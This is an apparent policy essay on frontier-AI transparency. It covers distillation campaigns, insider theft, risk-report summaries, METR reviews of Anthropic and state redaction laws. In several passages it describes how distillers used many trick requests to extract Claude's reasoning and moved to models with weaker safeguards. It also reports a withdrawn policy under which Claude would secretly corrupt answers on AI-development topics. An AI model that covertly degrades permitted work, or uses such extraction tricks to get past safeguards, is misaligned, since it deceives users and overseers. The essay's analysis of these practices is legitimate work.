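How much the Chinese developers gained is harder to say. The number of exchanges measures only their effort, and Anthropic has a stake in the answer. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company wants tighter export controls. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap between the two countries' models had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered as much. But Chinese researchers describe distillation in their own papers, so it is hard to doubt that it happens and that it helps.

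#### Theft by insiders

Prosecutors have also proved outright theft. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In 2022 and 2023, Ding uploaded thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the data-center systems that link them to a personal account while building ties to technology companies in China. He evaded Google's monitoring by pasting text from internal files into a notes app on a company laptop and converting the notes to PDFs. The stolen pages described the design of the machines Google uses to train its models, which is far more than any framework or transparency report contains.

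### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but the second gap is still only a rough guide to China's position.

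Public tests probably make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers also choose which results to advertise. Moonshot published results from 35 tests for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

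These estimates suggest that a single disclosure could shorten the lead over Chinese developers by roughly seven months at most, minus the time one of them would need to copy the technique. This limit is imprecise because an average for whole models may be wrong for any one technique. Even a few months may also matter a great deal to a government if the ability in question is breaking into computer networks.

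### Whether safety documents have helped

None of the gains described above came from a safety document that a company was legally required to publish. The distillers used fraudulent accounts and resold transcripts, and Ding had access as a Google employee. Distillation requires a model's answers in bulk, and safety frameworks don't contain any.

The lack of known cases in which a required disclosure helped a foreign developer does not show that none has or that none will. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and while Anthropic can trace a fraudulent account through the records it leaves, an engineer in Hangzhou who gets an idea from a published PDF leaves none. Still, an objector who predicts serious harm from required disclosures ought to explain why a rival would learn more from the document than from the model.

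Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports the view that copying a model depends on access to it. The company published the model's test results but did not release it to the general public. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, while Alibaba alone was making up to 3 million exchanges a day with models on general sale. The published scores may still have encouraged the Chinese government to invest more or plan a theft, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

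Zhipu's behavior is a better example for the objectors. Its researchers wanted to copy cyber abilities and first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but its safeguards spoiled the attempts. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. A detailed public comparison of how well each model resists copying could help the next distiller find the weaker models without this trial and error, so a developer has good reason to keep such results out of a transparency report until it has fixed the weaknesses.

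### Learning that something works

A developer can lose something valuable by disclosing a result, even without revealing how it was achieved. Most research ideas fail, so a company that learns one has succeeded elsewhere can commit its best people and most of its chips to it. A safety document that reports a surprising new ability might therefore help foreign rivals even if it describes no methods. This is the objectors' best argument, because redacting the method would not solve the problem.

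The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 are a good test of such claims. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that earn a reward. It also published charts showing that the model's scores in a mathematics competition rose with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

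DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and the finished model, R1, on January 20, 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 competition problems, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. In its paper, DeepSeek credits o1 as the first model to improve by reasoning at greater length. The gap between open and closed models was smallest around that time, according to *How far behind are open models?*.

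So far this favors the objectors, because OpenAI kept its method secret and lost most of its lead within about four months. But DeepSeek may have been fast partly because it was already pursuing the right approach. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1. It may also have had help from OpenAI's outputs. Mahmood testified to the House select committee on China in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through distillation. DeepSeek denies training on OpenAI's reasoning, though it concedes that the web pages it used contained some answers written by OpenAI's models.

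Even if the hint did save DeepSeek months, it came from the product and from charts that OpenAI published to promote it. OpenAI released a safety document for o1-preview on the same day, but rivals who could use the model didn't need the document to learn that it could reason. OpenAI could have kept that secret only by keeping the model off the market.

The claim that disclosure would harm national security is much stronger before a model is released. In July 2024, Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project code-named Strawberry. If a law had made OpenAI publish test results for its internal prototypes, rivals would have had firm evidence instead of rumors, perhaps many months before they could try the model. SB 53 avoids this by having developers send summaries of internal-use risk to a state agency and publish a transparency report only when they release the model. A rule that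 covers unreleased models should either do the same or let developers delay publication.

The kind of hint the document gives also matters. A rival who reads "Our model can now find serious flaws in widely used software" learns that the goal is reachable. If the document adds "It learned to do so after we trained it on a new kind of exercise", the rival also learns how to reach it, which saves far more work. Readers who want to judge the danger usually don't need the second sentence.

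### What secrecy costs

Secrecy also creates security risks, because governments and other developers cannot prepare for a danger they don't know about. If a new AI model can find holes in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, the people who maintain that software need to know before an attacker gets a similar model. The best Chinese models are some months behind, so a government that hears about a new ability right away can use those months to prepare.

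Developers need warnings from each other too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, often works on models from several companies. A developer that finds one and doesn't tell its competitors leaves their models and users exposed.

Governments can also make bad policy when companies keep quiet. In February Anthropic argued that China's rapid progress came partly from American models, and that outsiders who did not know about the distillation campaigns were taking that progress as proof that export controls on chips had failed. Anthropic wants those controls, so it has an interest in making this argument. Still, officials deciding whether to keep the controls needed to know about the campaigns, and for a long time only the companies could see them.

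A breach at OpenAI shows how long a developer can stay silent about a security failure. In early 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the FBI or the public, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. *The New York Times* revealed the breach more than a year later. OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but it did not warn other developers, which were attractive targets for the same reasons.

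Disclosure can be limited in both detail and audience. Privately warning the people who can fix a specific flaw provides most of the benefit of disclosing it. But nobody has a full list of those people, and a public notice with little technical detail will reach some that a private warning would miss, such as a hospital's software supplier or a small AI developer.

### When hiding details protects

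Security engineers distrust "security through obscurity", a defence that works only as long as the attacker doesn't know how it works. This distrust goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the history of computer security that obscurity will not work for AI either. They think developers can safely publish general details about risks, especially risks that other models have already shown. For specific vulnerabilities, they recommend telling the companies that can fix the problem before telling the public.

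Obscurity fails most clearly when an attacker can keep guessing. One of the developers in Anthropic's September report sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to extract its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the few tricks that worked in a much larger attack. Hiding how the defence worked could not have helped for long against someone who could run that many trials. Anthropic also warns that attackers now use AI to make sense of obscure systems that once took an expert weeks to understand.

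A good defence still works after it has been described publicly. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. A thief who reads about the limit still has to transfer a very large file slowly. The company can disclose that the control exists and what it is for, while withholding the exact limit and what triggers the alarm.

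Withholding does protect people in some circumstances:

- The developer has found a flaw and needs time to fix it. Publication can follow the repair.
- The secret is small and easy to replace, such as a password or the questions in a private test.
- An attacker gets few chances to guess and pays heavily for a wrong one, as a spy inside a company does.
- Nobody can fix the problem, as with instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous.

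A developer that asks to withhold a security detail should be able to say which of these applies. Only the last justifies withholding it indefinitely.

It also helps to distinguish disclosing valuable information from disclosing how it is protected. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic has said so publicly. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Analysts writing for Just Security argue that companies' technical defences against distillation have proved insufficient and want the government to impose sanctions. But if Anthropic's early results hold, it has protected the reasoning while describing the protection in public.

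Some safeguards do depend on users not knowing when they are operating, and this secrecy can harm honest users. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would silently intervene when people asked Claude for certain kinds of help with AI development, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that secretly corrupts its answers on subjects such as chip design to slow down other people's research. Many researchers were angry too, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". Because Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, the people it would affect could object even without knowing which questions would trigger it.

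## Publishing summaries in place of raw evaluations and training details

A developer with a good reason to keep something secret can often publish a shorter version of it, but every cut removes information a reader could have used to catch a mistake. Developers usually choose between publishing the raw data, a detailed summary and a bare conclusion.

### What a reader can check

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps untrained people answer questions about dangerous biology. One group gives 120 answers with the model's help and gets 41% right. Another gives 120 answers with only a search engine and gets 29% right. (The figures are invented.)

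If the developer publishes the raw evaluation data, meaning every question, answer and grade, readers can regrade the answers, throw out badly written questions and look for patterns the developer missed. But other developers can then train on the questions, and some of the answers may themselves be dangerous.

A detailed summary gives the two scores, the number of answers, who took part and how the developer graded them. The reader has to trust the grading but can still test whether the conclusion follows. The standard formula for the margin of error on a difference between two percentages gives

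1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 120 + 0.29 × 0.71 / 120) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. The measured benefit is also 12 points, so the real benefit could be anything from almost nothing to about 24 points. The test is too small to support either "the model gives novices little help" or "the model gives novices a lot of help", and a reader who knows the number of answers can see that.

If a developer publishes only a conclusion, such as "the risk is low", readers can do little except compare it with the developer's previous one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low" that August. Readers can tell from the labels alone that the estimate rose, but not by how much.

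Publishing the number of answers in the biology test lets readers check the result without helping a competitor or a terrorist. The same is true of many of the details that careful readers want most, such as definitions, ranges and who took part. A detailed summary can therefore keep much of the value of the raw data with a small part of the risk. But someone has to see the underlying records to find a mistake that the developer made before writing the summary, such as a miscounted answer.

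### Sorting an invented risk report

The table lists six lines from the full risk report of an imaginary developer that has just released a model, and shows what the public should see of each.

| Line in the full report | Decision | What the public reads | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute: 4.13 × 10^26 operations | Publish | "About 4 × 10^26 operations" | Rivals can estimate the total, and it doesn't show them how to use the computing power |
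| Data-filtering recipe: the rules, search terms and cutoff scores | Summarise | "We filtered out laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens. The filter caught 94% of a labelled sample of 2,000." | Rivals could copy the recipe, and readers need only its purpose and results |
| Biology test score: 41% with the model, 29% without | Publish | Both scores, the number of answers, who took part and the margin of error, but no questions | The scores contain no instructions, and the comparison shows how much the model helps |
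| Safeguard weakness: a way of wording requests that beats the weapons filter in seven tries out of ten | Withhold until repaired | "Testers found a serious weakness in the weapons filter. We will describe it after we repair it." | An attacker could use the details today |
| Research speed-up: 1.8 times, with evidence from five projects | Summarise | "Between 1.4 and 2.3 times our earlier pace", with a definition and the kinds of evidence used | The public needs a current figure, but the project evidence would show rivals where automation pays off |
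| Number of incidents: nine, two of them serious | Publish | Both numbers, the definition of an incident and the figures for the previous period | A count reveals no method |

Some decisions to withhold information are debatable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the commercially sensitive information that the company cannot share publicly. Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to withhold the size of a training run still in progress, but a weak reason to withhold a rounded total for a model already on sale.

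The developer should still mention the safeguard weakness. A reader who sees good test results and no mention of a problem will assume that the filter works. One sentence about an unnamed weakness corrects that impression without giving an attacker anything to try. If the repair takes much longer than expected, the developer should say so, because details withheld "until repaired" might otherwise never be published.

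A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so publishing only the incident count would penalise careful developers. Developers could also publish the share of their models' activity that they monitor, which would help readers judge whether a fall in incidents means safer models or less monitoring.

### What current rules require

Four rules already rely on summaries, and they differ in who gets to see more than the public does.

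| Rule | Subject of the public summary | Who receives a fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Training data | Nobody |
| EU AI Act template | Training data | The AI Office, if it asks for the technical documentation |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic-risk assessments for a new model | Nobody as a matter of routine |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework and risk report | The AI Office |

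AB 2013 gives developers no form to fill in. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with pages that describe their data mostly by category: public web pages, material licensed or bought from others, contributions from users and contractors, and synthetic data. A rival can learn almost nothing from descriptions this broad that it could not have guessed, but they are also of little use to a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while xAI's challenge continued.

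The European Commission issued a template in July 2025 that leaves developers less discretion. They must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped, or, for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, they need only say whether they have licences with rights holders and for which types of content. Asking for less detail about licences is sensible, because rivals can scrape the public web themselves but cannot see each other's contracts. Other parts of the template are too coarse to be very informative. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range.

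SB 53 does not say how detailed a large developer's risk summary must be, so a two-line summary might comply. The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, which gives the Attorney General some power to act against a misleading summary. But it excuses statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, so the ban is more likely to cover an invented result than flattering wording.

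Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and risk reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, but the summaries must still describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in place. These summaries could contain as little detail as California's, but a regulator holds the full report and can check the summary against it. Under AB 2013 no official sees the fuller record, so a misleading summary could go undetected until a lawsuit or a whistleblower exposed it.

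### Why a data summary may not inform anyone

Even an accurate summary can fail the people it is meant to help. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens with rules on training data. Its co-author Rishi Bommasani also led the California Report's argument for more disclosure, so the criticism comes from people who want transparency to work.

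One paper calls the mismatch between a law's purpose and the disclosures it requires the "specification gap". For example, AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. The answer is yes for almost any model trained on the web, so it doesn't tell a particular person whether the developer used her medical history. To find that out, she would need what the paper calls membership access, the ability to submit a document and learn whether it was in the training data. The paper ranks this above documentation but below access to samples or to the whole dataset. AB 2013 and the EU AI Act mostly require documentation.

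Membership access is worth considering where trade secrets are a concern, because each answer reveals only whether one document is in the dataset. A rival could still submit millions of documents and work out much of the dataset, so a developer would have to limit the number of queries or check who was asking. Documents also often overlap, and it isn't obvious how much of a page has to match before the answer should be yes.

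The "enforcement gap" exists because a data summary is hard to check against the model. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so outsiders who fail to extract a book have not shown that the developer left it out. Omissions are especially hard to catch because a tester has to know which missing source to look for. Questioning a model also can't reveal whether the people in its data consented or how much the company paid its data workers. Shen and colleagues suggest that complaints may have to come from workers or data vendors who know a statement is false.

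Finally, people may read an accurate disclosure and change nothing. Shen and colleagues call this the "outcome gap" and compare AI data summaries to nutrition labels on food. They cite a study of 18 transparency policies by Fung and colleagues, which found that public disclosures are often ineffective or even counterproductive. They also cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people neither understand nor use the information that disclosure laws produce.

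This last criticism matters less for safety summaries than for consumer labels, because a risk report can serve its purpose if a few hundred researchers, journalists and officials read it closely. But the specification gap applies fully to safety summaries. A request for "a summary of safeguards" will produce a list of safeguards, so a rule-maker who wants the public to know whether a model's safeguards work should ask for the results of attempts to defeat them.

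### How two summaries at Anthropic misled

The best-documented examples of misleading summaries come from Anthropic because it has published more about its risks than the law requires and has let outsiders compare some of its public wording with the underlying evidence. These examples are not evidence that its summaries are worse than other companies'.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Most of the other tests had become too easy to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked how likely the model was to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

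METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw the survey questions and corresponded with Anthropic about the answers. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the 16 employees surveyed had never directly answered the question. Five employees, including that one, had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with employees whose first answers implied low risk.

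The survey had another weakness that readers could not see from the summary. Its lowest answer option was a chance of less than 50%. Anthropic counted the fifteen people who chose it as believing that the model did not meet the threshold, though each of them could have thought there was a 40% chance that it would soon replace a junior colleague.

METR proposed a more accurate sentence, which said that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen had put the chance below 50% after follow-up. This sentence is longer than the original but contains no trade secret. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports of such automation in the months since the model's release.

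A public reader could have found some of these problems without METR, because the model's system card had already disclosed that five people changed or clarified their answers. But the missing answer became known only because METR could ask about individual responses.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the later example, which concerns research speed-up, Anthropic's public statement was accurate by the company's own best estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models up to July 15. The company's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the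 cause. A speed-up of 1.9 is therefore below the line, while 2.1 is above it.

In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version as well. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in that version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

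Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

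The statement "not yet by a factor of 2" left out how likely it was that the true speed-up exceeded 2. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the typical error is 0.2 in either direction (an invented error figure, since Anthropic has not published one), that chance is about 44%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower the chance, but not to zero, because the company called exceeding 2 plausible. A developer with a best estimate of 1.2 and the same error could have made the same statement when its chance of exceeding 2 was negligible.

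Anthropic did give the public some warning. SiliconANGLE reported in August that the company believed it had not reached the threshold but said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. That caveat shows that confidence had fallen but not how close the estimate was to the threshold. It was also easy to lose because it was separate from the number it qualified, and some accounts left it out. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, reported that research was significantly faster but "not yet twice as fast", although it did mention that the company's clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

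The commercial case for leaving out the private wording is weak. Rivals had already read in the public report that the speed-up was significant and below two. If they had read that it might be slightly above two, they would have learned nothing about how Anthropic achieved it and only a little more about how urgently they needed to respond. But readers trying to judge whether Anthropic had reached its own warning line had to wait about twelve weeks for METR's review.

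Anthropic's replies have dealt more with the redactions than with the August sentence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. According to an Associated Press report cited by Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them by saying the details had commercial value and would help competitors speed up their own research. Those are reasons to hide the evidence, but they don't explain why the public version sounded more certain than the private one.

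Anthropic has since changed its position on the threshold. Cotra notes that in early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met it, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

The same risk report shows why readers should distrust a summary with only one measure. On Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index, an internal model called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates that lead to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic published both results, but publishing only the index could have made the model look like a minor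 update.

A verdict of "below the threshold" also depends on where the threshold is. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only the verdict would not know the definition had changed, so a summary should report any such change alongside the result.

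### The argument for publishing evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic's research speed, argues that the public should see the evidence about risk as well as the conclusions. She considers much of the discussion about auditing AI companies premature, because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. She therefore recommends that outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of what they find as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but not that they had made the right judgment calls.

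Cotra claims three benefits. Companies would learn enough about their competitors' practices to try them on their own systems, which they need to do before they can agree on standards. Researchers outside the companies could help set those standards, and they would probably accept more delay in exchange for safety because they would gain less from faster AI. Other scientists could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

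Developers fear this benefit to competitors because a safety technique can turn out to be commercially valuable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Cotra responds, in part, that private sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult. Companies' researchers already read each other's system cards and risk reports to learn how to handle problems such as monitoring, but they find too little detail there. This is a good case for publishing how a monitoring system works and how often it fails, but not for publishing the training methods that make a model more capable.

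Cotra concedes that complete transparency is impossible because staff time is limited and some material must be redacted to protect intellectual property. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as its authors could. The standard Cotra proposes is therefore closer in practice to a very detailed summary than to raw data, and the disagreement with developers is narrower than it first appears.

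The public version of METR's assessment from its work at Anthropic omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that METR published only the part of its case that it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished evidence is stronger or merely different.

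### Marks of a summary that can be checked

A rule-maker can make summaries more honest without demanding the raw data. Each measure below would have improved at least one of Anthropic's sentences, and none requires a developer to reveal a training method.

- Give a range with the best estimate, and say how likely the true value is to fall inside it. If the result is close to a threshold, say how close. A range should also be narrow enough to be useful, unlike the EU template's middle band for text.
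- Describe the method well enough for a reader to see its weaknesses. For a survey, this means the question, the answers on offer, the number of people who replied, the number who didn't answer and any follow-up that changed the results.
- List the omissions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.
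- Name the main sources of uncertainty and the direction in which each might push the result. If the private version expresses more doubt than the public one, add the missing doubt to the public one.

Anthropic could have met most of these standards in August with a passage like this: "Our best estimate is that AI has sped up our progress by slightly less than a factor of 2. We think this is more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly be above 2. The estimate relies partly on internal training measurements, which we have left out because they could help other developers."

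## Writing redaction rights into a rule

When a developer redacts a document, it removes a specific passage or figure before publishing and marks the gap. Readers can notice a redaction more easily than an omission from a summary, which usually leaves no trace. Many redactions make little difference to readers. A redaction is material if a reader would need the removed content to judge the document's conclusion.

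A short clause in California's SB 53 lets developers make redactions "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Developers must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois copied the clause almost word for word, so the three laws differ mainly in who else can see the unredacted information and in the size of the fines.

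| Drafting choice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same | Same |
| Standard | "Necessary" | Same | Same |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Notice to readers | Character and justification, as far as the grounds allow | Same | Same |
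| How long the developer keeps the original | Five years | Five years | Five years; for audit reports, as long as a model is in use plus five years |
| Who may demand the original | Nobody named | Nobody named, but the new office may add filing duties | The yearly auditor |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

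All three clauses cover only what a developer removes from a document, but the laws require large developers to provide only summaries of their risk assessments. A developer that never puts an awkward result in its summary has arguably redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to notify readers. A drafter can close this gap by defining "redaction" to include leaving out required information on one of the permitted grounds.

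### Grounds and standard

SB 53 lets a developer make redactions to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity, but only its own. The developer needs another ground to remove someone else's secret, such as the questions in an outside evaluator's private test. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, the version the legislature first passed in 2025, also allowed redactions to protect employee and customer privacy. The final law does not list privacy, though a developer can still remove personal details if another law requires it.

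Of the grounds for redaction, public safety is the easiest to abuse, because a developer can describe almost any candid account of a dangerous model as a risk to the public. A rule can limit this by requiring the developer to state who could use the redacted passage and what it would let them do that they otherwise could not.

The standard for redactions determines how much a developer may cut once it has a valid ground. Suppose a developer's testers find a way to word requests that gets past its weapons filter. If redactions must be "necessary", the developer can remove the wording but not the fact that a serious weakness exists, because removing the wording is enough to stop an attacker from using it. If redactions need only be "reasonable", it could probably remove the whole paragraph, since a sensible company might do so out of caution. If redactions are at the developer's discretion,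 it could remove the entire section, and officials could not easily call that a violation.

Some bills use the phrase "appropriate redactions", which is too vague to be a standard by itself. To make it more specific, the first version of New York's bill defined the phrase by what was necessary, and an Illinois bill added "as necessary".

None of the three laws weighs the developer's interest against the public's need. Under SB 53, a developer may redact a real trade secret even if readers cannot judge the risk without it. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it considers the public benefit of disclosure. In its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed commercially sensitive information only where publication would reveal it "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". But the policy is looser than the law about what kinds of information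 can be redacted, since "commercially sensitive" covers much more than trade secrets.

A voluntary standard can change quickly. The February report also allowed redactions of text that "would directly increase misuse-related risk". By April, in the risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had dropped the word "directly". The broader wording lets the company remove general descriptions that might help an attacker indirectly, as well as instructions.

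### Who decides, and whether anyone checks

Developers have to make the first decision about what to redact, since only they know what is in the document. A rule-maker can then require an official to approve each redaction before publication, have someone check redactions afterwards, or rely on the developer's judgment. The three state laws mostly do the last. Two older American regimes offer some evidence on how well that works.

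#### Contracts in securities filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish their important contracts, but they can black out some of the terms. Before April 2019, they had to send the full contract to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), justify the redactions and ask for approval, which lasted for a limited time. Since then, they have been able to redact most contracts without asking. They must mark each gap with brackets and state on the first page that they have left information out. SEC staff can still ask for the full contract and the company's reasons for the redactions.

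The 2019 rule allowed a company to redact a term only if it was immaterial and publishing it would probably cause competitive harm. In 2021 the SEC loosened the second condition to require only that the company treat that type of term as private or confidential.

The best evidence that companies hide bad news this way comes from the period of advance approval. In a 2022 paper in *The Accounting Review*, Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su asked whether companies with bad news were more likely to request redactions. They could not read the redacted terms, so they measured bad news by how heavily investors were betting against a company's shares, after allowing for the company's known characteristics. Companies that faced heavier bets made more requests. The link was stronger where executives' pay depended more on the share price, where the risk of a lawsuit was lower and where outside monitoring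 was weaker. Among companies that requested redactions, those with heavier bets against them later performed worse and were more likely to suffer a sudden fall in their share price.

This is a correlation, and investors may bet against a company for reasons unrelated to its contracts. But it suggests that some companies redacted bad news even though officials were supposed to check every request. The study covers requests made under the old system, so it cannot show whether self-directed redaction made the problem worse.

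Investors can at least penalize companies for secrecy. Robert Verrecchia and Joseph Weber found in 2006 that companies tended not to redact their contracts when they needed to raise long-term capital, and that shares in companies that did redact were harder to trade. Audra Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson found in 2016 that nearly 40% of companies going public redacted something, and that these companies sold their shares at a deeper discount than those that redacted nothing.

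The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect, and most of the differences favor tighter rules for AI. An investor who distrusts a redacted contract can offer a lower price, but the public has no similar way to respond to a redacted risk report. Companies may redact only immaterial contract terms, whereas SB 53 allows material redactions. A contract also exists before anyone decides what to redact, so the gaps are visible, while a developer writes its own safety report and can leave out what it wants to hide without showing a gap.

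#### Confidentiality claims for chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets chemical makers claim that some of the product information they give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), including a chemical's name, is confidential. For the law's first 40 years, EPA rarely examined these claims. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained at least one confidentiality claim. EPA suspected that some claims were unjustified, but it challenged few because each challenge took so much staff time.

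In 2009 the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, found that the identities of about 17,000 of the more than 83,000 chemicals on EPA's list were secret. It also found that that year, up to August, companies had concealed the chemical's identity in more than half of the studies they sent EPA under a duty to report substantial risks. Workers can't use even an accurate study linking a chemical they handle to cancer if the study doesn't name the chemical.

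Congress reformed the law in 2016. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. EPA must review nearly all claims to keep a chemical's identity secret and at least a quarter of other claims.

The early results were modest. In 2019, after asking companies which chemicals they still made or used, EPA announced that more than 80% of the roughly 40,700 chemicals in active use had public identities. The 2009 figures imply that about 80% of all listed chemicals already did, though the two lists are not strictly comparable because the older one included many chemicals that nobody made any more. In 2021, EPA named 390 chemicals, about 5% of those in active use with secret identities, that were due to lose their confidential status because no company had properly asked to keep it.

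The share of claims that EPA upheld would be hard to interpret both before and after 2016. EPA ruled on too few claims before then for the share to mean much. Since then, companies have had a reason to drop weak claims before EPA can reject them, so the claims it rules on are probably stronger than average.

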